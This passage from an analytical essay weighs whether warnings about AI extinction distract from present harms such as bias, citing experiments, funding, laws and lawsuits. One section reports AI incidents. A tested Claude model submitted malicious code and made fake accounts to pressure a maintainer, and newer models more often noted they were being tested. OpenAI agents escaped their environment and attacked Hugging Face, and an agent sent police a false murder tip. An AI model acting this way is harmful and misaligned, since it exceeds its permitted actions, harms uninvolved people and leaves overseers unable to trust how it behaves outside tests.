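The evidence about companies is weaker. OpenAI whistleblowers complained that the company used restrictive agreements to keep employees from warning regulators, and Swoboda and colleagues infer that it wanted them to stay silent about every kind of harm. But a company can silence its staff about specific faults while its chief executive talks about distant risks.

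The veto is also weak evidence. It shows that people worried about catastrophe lost that fight, but the bill had already taken up legislators' time, which the ethics side says is scarce.

Swoboda and colleagues also reject the premise that these effects would amount to distraction. They argue that attention is not always zero-sum and that a risk as broad as extinction may lead people to think about other risks too. They concede that the discourse could cause "some" distraction. For example, someone worried about present harms might spend money on removing bias and toxic language from training data, which someone with a different view of existential risk might consider useless.

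They conclude that the distraction claims are "largely unsupported". That is a fair verdict on the evidence they examine, but it doesn't show that the claims are false. The reconstruction also doesn't address Whittaker's moral objection about whose harm counts, because none of the four effects is relevant to it.

### Warnings from people with something to gain

Gebru and Chowdhury argue that warnings of doom benefit AI companies. People worried about catastrophic risk usually reply that a risk can be real even if companies benefit from warning about it, just as burglary is real even though locksmiths profit from fear of it.

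Lovely also gives reasons to doubt the motive. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, told him that concern about extinction is "a very anti-industry belief", because companies building something that could kill everyone ought to face very strict laws. Nearly 700 people had signed the extinction statement by the time he wrote, and most were academics. Only one signatory ran a publicly traded company, and he found no Meta executives and nobody from Amazon, Apple or IBM.

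Some companies prefer to play down the risk of extinction. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems with AI deserved full attention and that many predictions about the technology were speculative. If a commercial motive discredits a warning about extinction, it also discredits Clegg's version of the distraction argument.

The ethics side has a better point about who leads the debate. In *AI and the falling sky*, a 2024 paper in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues argue that relying on AI companies for ethical guidance creates a conflict of interest, which they define as a situation where a secondary interest, such as money, tends to bias someone's judgement about a primary one. They cite a Stanford report's finding that authors with industry ties produced 71 percent more publications on AI ethics than academics did between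 2014 and 2022. In *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024), a blog post about the paper, they say that criticism of AI should begin with the power of the technology giants.

The fact that the risk may be real does not answer this criticism, because a biased speaker can pick a real danger and still leave out a more embarrassing one. Raji thought that if technology giants had to be the villain, "they would prefer for it to be abstract and long-term in timeline." Lovely finds that much more plausible than the idea that the companies want people to expect their products to kill them. Altman's record fits Raji's version well. In January 2023 he said the worst case was "lights out for all of us". By November he was saying he didn't think everyone would die, and that "current models are fine" without heavy regulation.

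Executives' statements deserve little weight in either direction, but quite a lot of expert concern remains without them. Hinton resigned from Google to speak more freely, and Yoshua Bengio, an academic and another pioneer of the field, shares his fear. Their opinions do not prove that the risk is real, but a salary from an AI company does not explain them.

People in AI safety should apply the same standard to their critics. Häggström speculates that scholars who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalized groups struggle to understand a danger that would kill everyone. Perhaps some do, but that is irrelevant to whether their criticisms are right.

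### How likely and how bad

After collecting evidence against the distraction argument, Grunewald decided that the argument was not very important. He reasons that a sensible society would give extinction some attention if the chance of it is considerable, and none if the chance is minuscule. Anyone who calls the subject a distraction has therefore already made a judgement about the risk, and Grunewald would rather people argued directly about its probability and scale. He wants the same for present harms, which he thinks writers too often illustrate with anecdotes instead of measuring.

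Häggström agrees that whether the risk is real is a core issue, and complains that AI ethicists rarely explain why they dismiss it. Some critics have given reasons, however. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that a negligent or malicious person using AI could do the feared damage much sooner than a rogue machine could. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, argue that extinction by a rogue AI is very unlikely.

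Price replies that it is not enough for a disaster to be unlikely, because the worse it would be, the less probable it must be before people can safely ignore it. He compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed seven people. NASA's managers had aimed for a catastrophic failure in no more than one launch in 100,000, while its engineers put the real risk at about one in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights. Price suggests that figure as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the whole species, so anyone who dismisses the danger would need to be extraordinarily confident.

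One objection is that this rule makes any sufficiently lurid story worth attention, however improbable. Price answers that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. In a 2022 survey that Lovely cites, nearly half of machine learning researchers put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 10 percent or more. These figures are guesses that can't be checked against past cases, but they are much too high to dismiss under Price's rule.

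Price's rule still leaves open how much attention AI should get compared with other dangers. Jecker and colleagues point out that nuclear weapons, climate change and drug-resistant infections also threaten enormous numbers of people. They think it is inconsistent to halt AI over existential risk while doing little about these threats, and they want the calculation to include AI's possible benefits, such as new antibiotics.

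They also defend the distraction argument. They argue that extinction makes such good headlines that people give it too much weight and overlook immediate threats. That is plausible, but they do not measure attention before and after the warnings, and they themselves cite a poll in which scientists were evidently still concerned about immediate threats after months of headlines about extinction. In that 2023 *Nature* poll of 1,600 scientists, most respondents' concerns were immediate or near-term, and 58 percent said that AI tools could entrench bias or discrimination in data.

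Much of the paper is about longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Jecker and colleagues object that its leading advocates are too uniform a group to speak for humanity, and that people who never come to exist are not wronged by not existing. Häggström responds that public debate need not rely on the far future. He still accepts the longtermist argument, but says it is simpler to point out that AI might kill people now alive, and their families, within years. If he is right about the danger, the objection about people who never exist matters little.

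Jecker and colleagues have better evidence about money. They report that William MacAskill, a leading longtermist, concedes that his view supports moving resources from present concerns, such as global poverty, to preventing existential risk. A donor who follows him would treat the two causes as substitutes, though the example here is poverty relief, not work on biased software.

Almost everyone in the dispute says that both kinds of harm matter. Jecker and colleagues recommend a "wide-angle lens" that takes existential risk seriously alongside other problems. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp say that their organization, AlgorithmWatch, takes current and long-term risks seriously, though they object to the focus on superhuman machines. But Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, admitted in 2022 that some people working on long-term AI policy "ignore, minimize,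 or just [do] not consider" immediate harms. Agreeing that both matter also doesn't settle how to divide resources between them. A regulator with ten investigators could truthfully say that both matter while assigning nine to future catastrophes and one to wrongful arrests.

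## What the evidence shows and where the dispute stands

Whether warnings about extinction take investigators, laws or money away from present harms is a factual question. Researchers have tested the easiest part, the effect on public opinion, with some care. There is less evidence about the effect on governments and funders.

### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000, 3,000 and 4,800 participants. All were American except 1,500 Britons in the second study. Each person saw either no headlines or five headlines with short lead texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the sets would differ in subject but not in tone.

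Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be, though not every study included every question. The table shows how the existential risk headlines changed these ratings.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harms (1 to 5) | +0.28, significant | – | +0.25, significant |
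| AI can cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18, significant | – | +0.12, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, some results will look significant by chance, so the table lists a result as significant only if it remained so after they corrected for the number of tests.

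The drop of 0.42 in the second study is the best evidence for distraction, and it narrowly missed statistical significance (corrected P = 0.051). But it did not recur in the third study, which was larger and had participants rate every statement about immediate harms instead of one picked at random. A calculation from that study's uncorrected P-value of 0.45 suggests that a real drop of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. Participants in the third study also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

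That is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people dismiss bias or job losses. It can't show what happens in a parliament or a newsroom, because the participants didn't have to give anything up. The first two studies also asked people to rank harms, which is closer to a real choice, but the published test of distraction uses the ratings.

The researchers also decided which headlines people saw, so their experiment can't detect the loss if an editor drops an investigation of hiring software to make room for a story about extinction. Five headlines also can't show the effect of years of coverage and lobbying. Hoes is suitably careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

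### Laws and money since 2023

In late 2023, Grunewald, who works on AI governance and places himself closer to the safety camp, looked for evidence beyond opinion. He pointed out that Biden's October executive order dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and that members of Congress had introduced bills on deepfakes and workers' rights. The British government's AI Safety Summit in November fitted the distraction argument better, since three of its four round tables on risk concerned extreme dangers.

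He also found that campaigners against present harms had gained Twitter followers at least as fast during and after the wave of extinction stories as before it. In Google search data, more interest in existential risk was associated with more searches for Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League and fewer about copyright, each by a modest 0.3 standard deviations. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. Ten foundations also promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. His fifth strand was the comparison with environmentalism, which he himself doubted.

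Grunewald called each piece of evidence weak, and none of it covers events after 2023. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so the August awards may reflect decisions made before the extinction statement. Governments have since weakened several protections against present harms, though fear of extinction is rarely the obvious reason.

The British case comes closest to what the distraction argument predicts. When the government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the institute's aims included studying social harms, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. On 14 February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts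 ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

The UK's AI Security Institute, which grew out of the alarm over extreme risks in 2023, kept those risks in its remit and dropped bias. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, gave national security, crime and economic growth as the reasons. The institute's priorities now included fraud and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, which are present harms, alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. In *AI Security Institute*, the technology secretary, Kyle (2025), told Parliament that the institute had never centred on bias and that his department dealt with it elsewhere. He also kept risks "from the models themselves" within the institute's remit. The AI Now Institute objected instead to a new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.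 Fear of extreme risks helps to explain why the institute existed, but security politics better explains why it dropped bias.

In the United States, Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and that July he signed an order telling federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The new order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), lists "unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism" among the concepts he wants kept out of AI. Those are central ideas in Noble's field. Trump justified the order by saying that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models" (quoted in Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies*, 2025). The order mentions only one "existential threat", which diversity programmes supposedly pose to reliable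 AI. People who want companies to correct for racism lost this fight to opponents of diversity programmes, who would probably have fought it even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction.

The European Union strengthened one protection and delayed others in a single amendment to its AI Act. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), the amendment banned apps that make fake nude images of people, from 2 December 2026, and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or decides on credit, so the delay affects the kind of harm that AI ethics is about. The amendment was part of a drive to simplify digital rules for business, which explains the delay better than concern about existential risk does. The ban shows that lawmakers can still act on a present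 harm when it is vivid enough.

Funding has moved the other way. Ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, set up Humanity AI, which the MacArthur Foundation describes as a five-year, $500 million initiative to give people a stake in the future of AI. In May 2026, Humanity AI announced $8 million for its first recipients and $10 million for an open call, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). Causeartist lists AI Now and Gebru's DAIR among nine organizations that received $500,000 each.

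That $18 million is less than 4 percent of the pledge, and nobody knows how much these organizations would have raised if AI safety had never attracted donors. But the money makes it hard to argue that talk of extinction has left two of its best-known critics without funding.

### How capable AI is

Gebru's claim that warnings of doom are sales talk relies on AI being much weaker than its makers say. Noble made a related claim in late 2025, when she told Wakelee-Lynch that, according to the latest research, language models "generally are a little bit more than 50 percent reliable". She did not name the research, and the figure means little without details of which questions the models were asked.

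A year later the figure gives a poor idea of what the best models can do. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, in November 2026. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. Computer proof checkers confirmed a formal version, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026) reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*

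Noble's underlying worry, that people trust chatbots too readily on consequential questions, is better supported than her number. NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) that a nonprofit had tested seven chatbots on how to vote before that month's American midterm elections, and that 14 percent of the October answers were wrong or out of date. For Claude the rate was one in three. Anthropic said that some safeguards may have been inactive in part of the test, but the nonprofit got comparable results on the ordinary website. A company whose model settles a famous problem can therefore still have a chatbot that misinforms voters.

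Bender (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that the term AI "does not refer to a coherent set of technologies and it never has". She lists programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, match faces and generate text, and says that calling them all AI creates the illusion of one thing that can learn flexibly, when they are separate and "all purpose-built".

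She is right that the label "AI" causes confusion. A language model's mathematical proof is no evidence that the Detroit police's face-matching software has improved. But "purpose-built" no longer describes the leading language models well, because the same systems write software, prove theorems and break into computer networks. Rejecting the label does not settle whether those systems are dangerous.

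None of this weakens the case about present harms. Noble's account of search does not depend on Google being bad at its job, since a capable company can still profit from search results that degrade people. Software that predicts reoffending from biased arrest records will stay biased no matter how good chatbots become. Better image generators make deepfake abuse easier.

### Is loss of control still hypothetical?

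In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its safeguards against hacking. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. When its staff replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that the target was a real, unrelated person. Yet when asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less but more often said that they were being tested, which makes it harder to know how they would behave outside a test.

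The same month, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped the company's research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. An agent is a system that carries out a task on its own instead of just answering questions. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and California sued OpenAI over it. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), from another lawsuit, alleges that companies later investigated thousands of similar events. In one, an AI agent sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

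In 2023 Hanna and Bender dismissed all-powerful rogue machines as a fantasy. AI systems do now go rogue in a limited sense, so loss of control in general is no longer hypothetical, though extinction still is. Breaking into a website is far less extreme than overpowering humanity, and the incidents don't show how likely AI is to overpower humanity.

They do make it harder to separate the two camps' subjects. A false murder tip could send police after an innocent person, as a facial recognition error did with Robert Williams. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI and calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. Gebru similarly wants companies to answer for faulty products under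 existing law, though the fault in this case was that OpenAI lost control of its AI.

### How far apart the researchers are

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined whether safety and ethics researchers work together. They used keywords and a language model to pick out papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. They found that 83.1 percent of collaborations were between people in the same field.

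That figure overstates the split. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5 percent of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2 percent of ethics researchers' were within their own field. For every 100 partnerships between two safety researchers, those percentages imply about 77 between two ethics researchers and 36 between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. Of those 213 partnerships, 177, or 83.1 percent, are within one field. This calculation holds only if it excludes "mixed" authors, whose papers contained keywords from both fields and who made up 51 percent of authors on the map.

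Roytburg and Miller found that 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other within five co-authorship steps, moderately below the 21.5 percent they found after shuffling the labels at random. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the fields, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign of fragility. But the figure was still 52.9 percent with shuffled labels, so most of that concentration is unrelated to the divide.

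In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) think that part of the problem is how people define safety. They reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers from a search that ended in November 2023 and sorted them by the risks they addressed. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, and only a few papers discussed existential risk directly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues older work on making aircraft, medicines and software safe, and that presenting it as a project about extinction puts off people who could contribute. They don't want anyone to stop studying existential risk.

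This breadth is partly a result of their method. They searched for words beginning with "robust", which brings in a lot of ordinary engineering, and left out the online forums where many people worried about extinction publish. The review shows that a broader field of AI safety exists, but it doesn't show that the people who dominate public debate about extinction belong to it.

### Suing over both kinds of harm

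Cooperation has gone further in the courts. On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen and the child safety group Heat Initiative, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing new models, arguing that this breaks California's law against unfair business practices. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the complaint cites recent attacks by AI agents and warnings from the companies' own leaders about the danger to civilization. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, recalls Amodei's estimate of a one in four chance that things go "really, really badly" and Musk's remark about "civilization destruction".

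Chowdhury and Gebru argued that warnings like these serve the companies. The warnings may have done so in 2023, but here the plaintiffs are using them as evidence against the people who gave them. No court has yet decided whether that argument succeeds.

The plaintiffs also say that they had to divert resources from planned work to deal with the dangers of advanced AI. The distraction argument describes this kind of diversion, but they blame the companies' products, not the people warning about them. The claim may also help the plaintiffs show that they suffered a loss and are entitled to sue.

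State governments have used the same lawsuits to address both present and future harms. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 for allegedly harming children, and in September asked the judge to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. In October eight more states sued, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. They asked for financial penalties and a ban on self-improving models unless OpenAI could ensure that the models shared human values. In these cases, anger about present harms has helped bring future harms before a judge, and neither concern has displaced the other so far.

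### A middle position

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan want to reform institutions, and reject both the expectation that superintelligence will remake society and the defence of the status quo. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, which puts them at odds with Bender. But they argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on what the models can do. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They think the most neglected defence is resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm from AI.

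Some of that work would probably address the concerns of both camps. A police force that checks its tips before acting is less likely to arrest the wrong person, whether the tip came from a biased face-matching program or a runaway AI agent. But institutions change slowly, and anyone who expects AI to escape human control within a few years will think such resilience would come too late.
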